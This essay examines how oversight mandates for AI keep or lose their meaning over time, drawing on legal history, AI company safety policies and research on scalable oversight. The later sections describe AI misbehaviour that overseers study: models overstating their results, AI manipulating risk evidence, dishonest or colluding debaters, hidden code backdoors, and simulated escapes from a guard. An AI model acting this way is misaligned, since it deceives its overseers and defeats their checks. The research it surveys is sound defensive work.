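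Those libraries could also hold a digital fingerprint of every file, a short code that a computer calculates from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. A fingerprint cannot show that a log was accurate when it was written, and the methods for calculating fingerprints become less secure over time. Researchers broke SHA-1, once a standard method, in 2017, so archivists would have to add new fingerprints before the old ones became unreliable.

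The best test of such an archive would be to have new recruits use it each year. The office could ask them to pick an old version at random, find its files, get it running and reproduce a test result from the time. If they could not, older colleagues might still know what was missing. This would also give the recruits some practice.

An AI overseer's staff in 2267 could then run the original 2027 system on a simulation of that August's grid and see whether it would have cut the rural district's power. No earlier inspectorate could run such a test. The staff would have to treat the result with caution, because the old system was never built for that grid's power stations and demand. Even a clear result would show only what the old system would have done, and they would still have to work out what its founders meant by a reliable supply.

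## How commitments keep or lose their meaning

The grid office's mandate could reach 2267 with its wording unchanged and still protect something different from what its founders intended. *Meaning drift* is change over time in what people take a rule's words to require, while the text stays the same. Because nobody has to amend or repeal anything, opponents have no vote to fight, and historians may find no date on which the change happened.

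A commitment's meaning can drift because words, circumstances or interpreters change. The word "reliable" would change if engineers came to use it for a national average. If most homes had batteries by 2267, a few hours without mains power might hardly count as an interruption, except to people who could not afford a battery. An office run by lawyers might read the mandate as a promise to each customer, while one run by statisticians might read it as a national target.

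### The free man of Magna Carta

In June 1215, rebel barons forced King John of England to accept Magna Carta. In The Magna Carta Project's translation, he granted its liberties to "all the free men of our kingdom" and their heirs forever. In clause 39, he promised that nobody would seize, imprison, dispossess or exile a free man (*liber homo*) without the lawful judgment of his peers "or [and]" the law of the land. The translation printed with Champion's essay *Magna Carta after 800 Years* gives both words because the Latin *vel* can mean either. With "or", the king had to meet only one of the two conditions.

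The pope annulled Magna Carta within about ten weeks, but later kings reissued it. Edward I confirmed the 1225 version in 1297, and this was the text seventeenth-century lawyers relied on, according to Liberty Fund's *1215*.

In 1215 the phrase "free man" left out perhaps half the population. Villeins were peasants who owed labour to a lord, could not leave his land without permission and could not sue him in the king's courts over their land. Today many people read the clause as a guarantee for everyone, and a version of it is still law in England. All three sources of drift helped to bring this about:

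- *Words.* "Free man" was originally a legal status, the opposite of "villein". As people forgot the status, the phrase began to suggest anyone at all. Lawyers also came to read "judgment of his peers" as trial by jury, although English courts had hardly begun to use juries in criminal trials in 1215.
- *Circumstances.* After the Black Death killed much of the workforce, villeins could bargain for better terms or leave, and by 1600 almost none remained. The clause then covered nearly everyone, even on its narrowest reading.
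- *Interpreters.* Edward Coke, a chief justice whom James I had dismissed, needed old authority for limiting the power of kings. He wrote that the clause protected even villeins against everyone except their own lords. Edward I had told his judges to apply the charter as common law, and Coke explained this as "the law common to all", according to *Magna Carta and the Common Law*.

Parliament also extended the protection openly, in a statute of 1354 that covered every man, whatever his "estate or condition". So drift does not explain the whole change, and it is hard to say how much effect Coke's reading would have had without the statute.

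This drift gave more people more protection, but Magna Carta is famous partly because its protections grew, and promises whose protections shrank are easier to forget. Parliament has repealed most of the charter's other clauses. Many were precise, such as an order to remove fish-weirs from the Thames, and stopped mattering once the problem they addressed had gone.

### How fast words change

Linguists can measure how the meanings of words change, though not yet very well. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) used *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. In older texts, for example, "broadcast" appears near words about sowing seed, and in recent ones near words about radio and television. Using six collections of texts in four languages, covering two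 centuries, the researchers calculated embeddings for successive periods, aligned them, and measured how far each word had moved.

They proposed two laws. The first is that common words change more slowly than rare ones, with the rate of change proportional to f⁻ᵃ, where f is how often people use the word and a is a positive number. If a were 0.5, a word used a hundred times less often would change ten times as fast. The second is that among equally common words, those with more senses change faster.

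Both laws are in dispute. The computer has less text from which to measure a rare word's position, so the measurements vary more even if the word's meaning doesn't change. In 2017 Haim Dubossarsky and colleagues tested this with artificial collections in which no real change could have occurred, and still found much of the pattern. The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) concluded that the question was still open.

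Even if the laws held, they would give conflicting predictions for a mandate, because its most important words would probably be common but have several senses, like "fair", "safe" and "reliable". The method could still help detect a change in meaning. Every ten years, the grid office could compare its recent reports with its earliest ones to see whether "reliable" had begun to appear among different words. The comparison would not show which use was right, but someone would at least have to explain the difference.

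### Fixed meaning or evolving meaning

Judges have argued for generations about how to apply an old constitutional text to new situations. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that police who tapped a telephone line without entering the house had not conducted a search. In 1967 it decided that secretly recording a call from a public phone booth was a search.

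*Originalists* believe that a constitution's words keep the meaning they had for the public that adopted them. Their best argument is that the power to amend a constitution belongs to voters and legislators, so a judge who updates it by interpretation takes a decision that belongs to them. Originalists can apply an old meaning to new technology. In 2001 Justice Antonin Scalia, the best-known originalist, wrote the opinion that generally requires police to get a warrant before they scan a house with a heat-sensing camera.

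However, the original meaning may be hard to find. In 2008 the US Supreme Court considered whether the right to "keep and bear arms" belonged to individuals or only to people serving in a militia. The majority and the main dissent both relied on eighteenth-century history but reached opposite answers. The linguist Dennis Baron later examined about 1,500 early uses of "bear arms" and found that all but a handful concerned war or other organised armed action. That evidence favours the dissenters, but it came a decade after the decision. Originalism also ties people to the views of a public that excluded women and enslaved people from voting, and the constitution is very hard to amend.

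Supporters of *evolving interpretation* reply that founders often choose broad words so that later generations can apply them to situations nobody could foresee. Canada's constitution of 1867 let the government appoint "qualified persons" to the Senate. In 1928 the Supreme Court of Canada held that women did not qualify, because they could not hold public office in 1867. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, reversed the ruling a year later. It compared the constitution to "a living tree" that could grow within natural limits.

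But judges who can extend a protection can also reduce it. The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, and its framers included this largely to stop states from rescuing debtors at their creditors' expense. In the Depression, Minnesota let farmers and homeowners postpone losing their mortgaged property, and in 1934 the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Many people would call the ruling humane, but it weakened a constitutional limit in the kind of emergency for which the framers had written it. An overseer's mandate would face the same pressure in a blackout.

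Neither approach removes the influence of the people who apply it. In 1973 the Supreme Court found a right to abortion in the Fourteenth Amendment. By 2022 all nine justices had been replaced, and the Court found no such right in the same text.

### Trusts whose purpose has failed

Charities have a more practical version of the problem, because money keeps arriving after its purpose has disappeared. When the purpose of a charitable trust becomes impossible or impractical to carry out, English and American courts can redirect the money to a similar purpose under a doctrine called *cy-près*, from the Norman French for "as near as possible".

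Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861 and left money to turn public opinion against slavery and to help people who had escaped from it. His relatives wanted the money, and the United States abolished slavery before the case was decided. In 1867 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the money should go to helping people recently freed from slavery.

Courts do not redirect charitable gifts merely because the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck left a fortune in oil shares to help people in Marin County, a wealthy area near San Francisco. After her death in 1975, its value grew from about $10 million to several hundred million. The foundation managing it asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, but a California court refused in 1986. English law has been more flexible since 1960. Roughly, a court can change a gift's purpose once the original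 one is no longer a suitable and effective way to use the gift, provided the change respects the spirit in which the donor gave it.

Cy-près is most useful to an overseer because it requires trustees who want a new purpose to persuade someone else, in public, that the old one has failed. The new purpose must also be close to the old one. A judge may get this wrong, but trustees with the power to redirect the money themselves could choose the purpose they had always preferred and call it the closest.

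### The waqf

A *waqf* is an Islamic endowment in which an owner dedicates property, often land or a building, to a purpose such as a school, a fountain or the support of a family. In principle the dedication is permanent, and the manager must follow the founder's conditions exactly. According to *Role of Waqf in the Welfare of the Ummah* (2021), the manager can release a property from the endowment only by exchanging it, with a local court's approval, for another of equal value that serves the same purpose and the same people.

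In *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001), the economist Timur Kuran argues that the waqf, or Islamic endowment, began as a bargain in which owners provided social services and their property became safer from the ruler. The system supplied public services across the Middle East for centuries. The bargain depended on terms that nobody could easily change, and in Kuran's view these same terms left waqfs unable to adapt. If a founder paid for an inn on a caravan route, fixed the number of staff and their wages, and trade later moved elsewhere, the manager had no clear authority to close the inn and fund a clinic, or to combine its income with that of another waqf. European cities and universities, by contrast, could usually change their own rules. In the nineteenth century, Middle Eastern governments set up municipalities to provide such services and took control of many waqfs.

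Kuran acknowledges that managers often got round founders' instructions, but his critics think this flexibility was more than evasion. The historian Miriam Hoexter complained in the 1980s that most studies looked at legal theory and the ways round it, and proposed studying how flexible one institution had been in practice. Khashan's *Ijtihad-based Developments of the Waqf System in Islam* describes how jurists developed the system through independent legal reasoning. Ottoman jurists, for instance, came to accept endowments of cash, although many earlier authorities had insisted on land and buildings. Founders could also reserve a right to change a waqf's conditions or even its purpose, as IslamicMarkets' *The Ten Conditions of Waqf* explains, but this right is little help after the founder's death.

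The critics have shown that waqfs adapted, which rules out the simplest version of Kuran's argument. It is harder to tell how much slower or more expensive adapting this way was than openly changing the terms would have been. The timing doesn't prove that waqfs were rigid, because governments also wanted their income and could have seized well-run endowments for that reason alone.

### Details or purposes

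A legislature writing a mandate must choose between a specific target and a general goal. It could order the grid company to keep every customer's power cuts below two hours a year. Anyone could check this, but the company could still comply while cutting everyone off for an hour and fifty-nine minutes, and by 2267 two hours might be trivial or disastrous. An order to keep the supply reliable will make sense for as long as people use electricity, but it gives power to whoever decides what "reliable" means.

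A purpose can therefore last longer than a detailed rule but protect much less. A promise that humans will always control AI could survive for centuries if "control" came to mean signing a form.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses both methods. Article 14 states a purpose, effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but the law leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says these standards should turn legal requirements into "concrete processes and workflows". A company that follows the official European standards can presume it complies with the requirements they cover. The committees that write standards include industry experts, so the first people to decide what "effective" oversight means in practice may work for the companies that need overseeing.

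The Act sets extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which by default means those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. This threshold is easy to check but likely to become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would need only about 4 × 10²² five years later, far below the threshold. The legislators expected something like this, so they let the European Commission change the number and apply the duties to models below it. Even this precise rule therefore depends on officials who are willing and competent to update it.

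### How the EU postponed its own deadline

The AI Act's duty of human oversight was due to apply to many high-risk systems, including some in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, on 27 July, the Act's first substantive amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force, the National Law Review reports. It moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

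The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments approved it. The stated reason, the law firm Cobalt explains, was that standards, guidelines and the system for assessing products were unfinished. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once it confirmed that the standards were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead. This took away some of the Commission's discretion over when the duties would begin.

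It is reasonable not to enforce a duty before anyone has explained how to meet it. But the delay also gave companies that disliked the duties a reason to hope the standards would be late. The promise of effective oversight stayed in Article 14 during those sixteen months, but most providers had no legal obligation to fulfill it.

### How Anthropic's safety policy changed

AI companies can revise their own commitments much faster. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. The early versions promised that if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a particular way, Anthropic would have specified safeguards in place before going further. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause development if the safeguards were missing.

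Within a year, Anthropic had trouble following the details of its policy. In 2024 its page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* listed small breaches, including a set of tests finished three days late. The company extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, it said, the short deadline had led to rushed work. It also dropped requirements such as a fixed safety margin that its staff did not know how to measure.

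The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It would still delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had lost interest in regulation, and one company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, careless ones would set the pace.

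Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned commitments, including a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic replies, in effect, that it always intended the policy to be a living document. Both can be right, because outsiders who relied on a promise lose something when a company changes it, even if the company had reserved the right to do so.

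Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with no outsider having to agree. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The EU could not delay Article 14 without a public vote in Parliament, whereas Anthropic only has to publish its new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic does keep a log of changes with reasons, so readers can tell an amendment from a drift in meaning.

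The line between the two is clearest in the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic has reworded repeatedly:

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI that fully automates entry-level research, and AI that dramatically accelerates progress |
| February 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, or fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
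| April 2026 | As before, but the doubling refers to AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | As before, but the doubling must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration |

Readers had noticed that the February wording could mean two things. Anthropic told the public that its April correction did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's own change log it described "some substantive changes" to reflect the original intent. In July it ruled out a case that the earlier text had left open. The threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but something else was slowing it down, so that overall progress stayed steady.

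Even the revised wording left room for disagreement, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted figures and thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that the company had already crossed it. On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest model had not met the threshold. A day later it told investors that the company had met it, because the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects from future models.

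As Zinner points out, the last two statements are compatible. But the people involved disagreed about whether the text's conditions had been met, even though they had a numerical threshold, recent data and, in some cases, colleagues who had written the text. The staff of 2267 would not be able to ask any of its writers.

OpenAI has also moved from a fixed limit towards a judgement. Under its December 2023 framework, it would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was rated "medium" or lower. Under the April 2025 version, the test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a highly capable model. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders accept or reject that advice, with oversight from a board committee. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also consider loosening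 its requirements if a rival had already released a similarly dangerous model.

Anthropic found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid", so it now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. It acknowledges that this flexibility has a drawback, because people may differ widely about what makes such an argument good.

### Documents that define a model's values

Some companies also write documents describing how a model should behave, and use them in training. In May 2023, Anthropic published the first *constitution* for its model Claude, a list of principles from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a long description of the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Claude had struggled to apply the old instructions to situations they did not cover, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic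 releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Anthropic decided on this change itself, though it thanks outside reviewers.

The law professor Yuval Shany discusses where Claude's new constitution falls between rules and standards. He sees another change from the 2023 version in how much attention it gives to Claude compared with users and humanity in general (University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). A revision for clarity can also change whose interests a document emphasises.

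Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) differs from a waqf deed or a statute in that its interpreter, Claude, is also its subject. The document is the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, but Claude applies it in millions of conversations without a human interpreter present. It asks Claude to resolve unclear passages by choosing the reading that makes the whole document most coherent, much as thoughtful judges do. But parties can appeal a judge's reading, while users who never see the reasoning behind an answer may not know that there was anything to dispute.

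The constitution also absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone build weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Anthropic asks Claude to keep to these prohibitions even when it cannot immediately answer an argument against them. The company accepts that a fixed rule will sometimes give the wrong result, because a model that followed every clever argument would be easy to manipulate.

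### When the AI has the better argument

Human overseers may need similar protection from arguments by AI. Suppose the rural district complains about its nightly power cuts, and the grid system submits a brief arguing that the cuts are lawful. The brief cites every use of "reliable" since 2027 and forty earlier rulings, it includes a careful comparison with foreign law, and nobody in the office can find a mistake in it.

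AI systems were already persuasive before they could write such a brief. In an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater about 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Those debates lasted minutes and concerned political questions, so they are weak evidence about trained lawyers. But an office that simply adopted the most convincing interpretation would give up more of its authority to the AI system as the system improved.

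Courts often hear parties with unequal lawyers, but they do not let the better lawyer decide the case. In 1610 Coke ruled against the London College of Physicians, which could fine unlicensed doctors and keep half the money, partly because nobody should be a judge in his own cause. Under the same principle, the grid system could explain how it interprets the mandate but could not settle the question. Anthropic already invites this kind of comment, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the dangers from its own models. Anthropic also warns that future AI may do much of the research behind such assessments, and that people should then consider whether it has manipulated the evidence.

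It is not enough for humans to make the decision if they only repeat what the AI told them. In contract law, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. A legislature could similarly require the office to choose the reading of an unclear mandate that gives the AI system less freedom, until someone with proper authority decides otherwise. The system's skill in argument would then matter less, because convincing the office that the mandate is ambiguous would leave the system with less freedom.

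Founders could also give later readers examples. When Thomas Macaulay drafted a criminal code for India in the 1830s, he attached short illustrations to many sections, each describing what an imaginary person did and whether it was a crime. The code became law in 1860 and stayed in force until 2024. The grid office's founders could have written that a supply is unreliable if one district loses power every night so that others can keep theirs. Examples also become dated, but later readers would find it harder to explain away a concrete case than to redefine a word like "reliable".

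The office should not have the last word on its own mandate either, since a captured overseer could reinterpret the mandate to escape its duties. A court that can hear from both the residents and the company seems the best choice for ordinary disputes. The legislature should have to vote for any new reading that would permanently widen what the AI system may do, for much the same reason that trustees cannot redirect a charity by themselves. Legislators would understand the brief no better than the engineers did, but they can ask people in the district if lights going out every night fits what they mean by a reliable supply, and voters can remove legislators who ignore the answer.

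This arrangement would sometimes reject a correct argument. The nightly cuts might be the cheapest way to prevent a national blackout, and the country would then spend money on spare power stations it did not need. The country could reverse that mistake at the next review. If it wrongly accepted the argument, the system would cite the ruling as a precedent in its next brief.

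## When the overseen system improves faster than the overseer

A country can undo a mistaken ruling about its power grid only if the next reviewers still understand the system. Understanding it becomes harder when the system changes more between reviews than the overseer's staff can learn in that time.

### Years for a law, months for a model

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill they were already debating. The Act came into force in August 2024. After a postponement, many of its duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal.

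Developing standards and training experts also take years. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to develop a standard, and it reviews each one at least every five years. A doctorate takes roughly four to six years. A student who began a five-year doctorate on AI safety in September 2021 started before ChatGPT existed and finished the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

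Governments can legislate quickly. The British Parliament passed an emergency coronavirus law in less than a week in 2020, and the EU took only eight months to postpone its AI rules. But much of the usual delay is useful because it gives people time to object to a bill and find mistakes in it.

AI developers work on a much shorter timescale. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude did this under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Any such percentage also depends on how one divides up the work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks in a leading company's research and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI can automate it. Counting every task equally would give a different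 share from weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them.

OpenAI has released a different measure, *pretraining loss*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it gives probability pᵢ to the piece that actually comes next, its loss over N pieces is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

so a lower loss means better predictions. In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, which is 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, its models used to give the correct next piece about 2 per cent more probability each year, on average, and now gain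 about 17 per cent a year.

That doesn't mean AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Models improved a great deal in between, mostly through the training that follows pretraining. gw (2026), in the LessWrong comment *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. METR's researchers have since noted that two broader indexes of capability show no such break in their trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

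METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic is more modest, putting progress on well-specified tasks at roughly double its earlier pace. According to Globaia's summary of the study, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speedup, mainly by helping human researchers. It did not think AI could yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

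Measuring the pace of improvement is also getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Tests that were supposed to challenge models for years now become too easy within months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A testing standard that takes three years to write could therefore be out of date when it appears.

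### Where AI research still needs people

AI can do much of the work of research, but not all of it. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

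*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two tests in which agents took on the central questions of unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI gave six models some of its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

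Models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can easily check the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because it allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not emphasised.

These results make it unlikely that AI already improves itself without much human help. They are less reassuring about oversight, which can fall behind long before that. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described why in 1967. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

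1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a team spends 90 days writing a program and 10 days reviewing it. If AI makes the writing 45 times faster, the job takes 12 days instead of 100, but review still takes 10 days, so its share of the time rises from 10 per cent to 83. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that something similar has happened at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. A manager who wants to go faster now has little to cut except the review.

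### Whether slow institutions are a protection

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. On this view, overseers have longer to prepare than the rate of improvement in models suggests. Kapoor and colleagues still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

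Their argument fits the grid office fairly well. The company cannot install a new version until the office approves it, so the office controls how often the grid changes, but not how much changes with each version. If the pace of progress has doubled, a version that arrives after five years brings what used to be ten years of change, and the staff have to understand all of it at once.

The argument is weaker for AI developers, who are best able to adopt what they build. A company can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training, with no customers to persuade and few procedures to rewrite. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid repeated self-improvement without human oversight, given how uncertain they are about alignment. He was discussing limits that developers might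 agree on. Such limits would give overseers more time, but overseers would still need a way to check systems more capable than themselves.

### How a weaker judge can check a stronger system

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard in front of an audience. The result was 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number nobody had managed to factor. Cole is said to have spent three years of Sundays finding the two factors, but anyone could check them by hand in an afternoon.

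Proof-checking software extends this to much harder problems. In a language such as Lean, a small program follows fixed rules to check every step of a proof. The result doesn't depend on how clever or persuasive the prover is, so a weak overseer can accept a proof from a system it doesn't trust.

However, someone has to write down exactly what the system should prove. The grid office could require a proof that a switching plan never overloads a power line in a mathematical model of the grid. Engineers would then have to make sure that the model matches the real cables, and no proof could settle what "reliable" ought to mean.

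For questions without a formal proof, a judge might listen to a *debate* between two AI systems, as Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Suppose the grid system claims that the country will have a blackout unless it cuts power to the rural district, based on a calculation with ten thousand steps, too many for anyone in the office to read. A second system looks for the weakest step and argues that it understates the capacity of one power line. The first system defends its figure, and they narrow the dispute until an engineer can settle it by measuring the line. In theory, if both systems debate perfectly, a judge who can check only short proofs can reach the right answer even when the full proof would be impossibly long.

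Experiments give debate some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about stories they had not read. They answered 88 per cent correctly after a debate between two models that had read the story, compared with 60 per cent without any debate. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model or the people alone.

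But real debaters may not play perfectly. Beth Barnes and Christiano warned in 2020 that a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and tangled that its honest opponent could not find the mistake, even while knowing there was one. The two debaters might also cooperate to fool the judge, especially if they were copies of the same model. The engineer in the example must also be able to measure the line, a skill the office could lose if it let AI do all such work.

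### Four games between guards and escapees

People could also oversee a very strong AI system through a chain, checking a system slightly more capable than themselves, using that system to check a stronger one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed. The paper uses four games in which one language model, the "Guard", tries to oversee another, the "Houdini", which tries to get past it.

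They rated the players as chess federations do. If the Guard has a rating of G in a particular game and the Houdini has H, the Guard should win with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

They compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by scores from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the original Guard, with the best number of links in the chain. That is a large gap, given that only 79 points separated the top models of Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI.

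| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side of an argument between two models | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping over five simulated months | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is the least impressive of the four, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more from extra ability than the guards did. Engels and colleagues traced this to more capable attackers producing more backdoors that worked. Those attackers were no better at hiding a working backdoor.

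These percentages are poor forecasts of real oversight because the researchers told the models to misbehave, used simple games, and extrapolated from models available in early 2025. A model acting out an escape may also behave differently from one that is actually trying to escape. The equations are more useful for showing when a chain would help.

In the simplest case, extra ability helps Guards and Houdinis equally. Let A be the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, D the total gap in ability, and n the number of links. Engels and colleagues' equations then give the Guard a margin of A − D/n rating points at each link, and oversight succeeds only if the Guard wins at every link. The table uses D = 800 points.

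| Links in the chain | Success if the game favours the Guard by 600 points | Success if the game favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 65% | 0.03% |

Adding links makes each step smaller but creates more chances to fail. A moderate number of links helps a lot when the game favours the Guard. In an even game, the Guard is the weaker player at every link, so a longer chain makes failure more likely. An overseer should therefore look for tasks where checking is easier than cheating before it adds more AI checkers.

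Developers have begun to use such chains anyway. According to Zeeb's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (2026), OpenAI had earlier models supervise the training of GPT-6 Astra. METR has tested a single link by asking one model to notice when another was secretly doing a second task alongside its assigned one. Detection depended on the relative strength of the two models (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

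### Judging research before anyone has results

Overseers of an AI system that designs its successor have to judge research plans as well as finished work. For example, if a company proposes a new way to train the next grid system, the office has to decide whether the plan is sensible before there is anything to test.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, examined whether AI could help with such decisions. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then scored the proposals again. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about 53 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements made after discussion, on pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimated human agreement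 on the remaining 92 pairs at 77 per cent.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60 per cent of the pairs. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between about 40 and 60 per cent, so even that result was barely distinguishable from luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance, although both were among the strongest at long practical tasks. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

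The test is too small to show that newer models are worse judges. One LessWrong commenter doubted that either the people or the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 also did better on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, scoring 69 per cent, and Baig and colleagues think later models could catch up with people. But there is no sign yet that models are improving at this as rapidly as they have in programming and mathematics. This may be partly because models can practise on millions of problems with known answers in those fields, whereas experts barely agree on which proposals are good.

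*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with papers that human researchers later published. In a blind review, experts thought the AI proposals were closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in their chances of success. This suggests that a weak or busy reviewer who relied on how well a proposal read would miss its main weakness.

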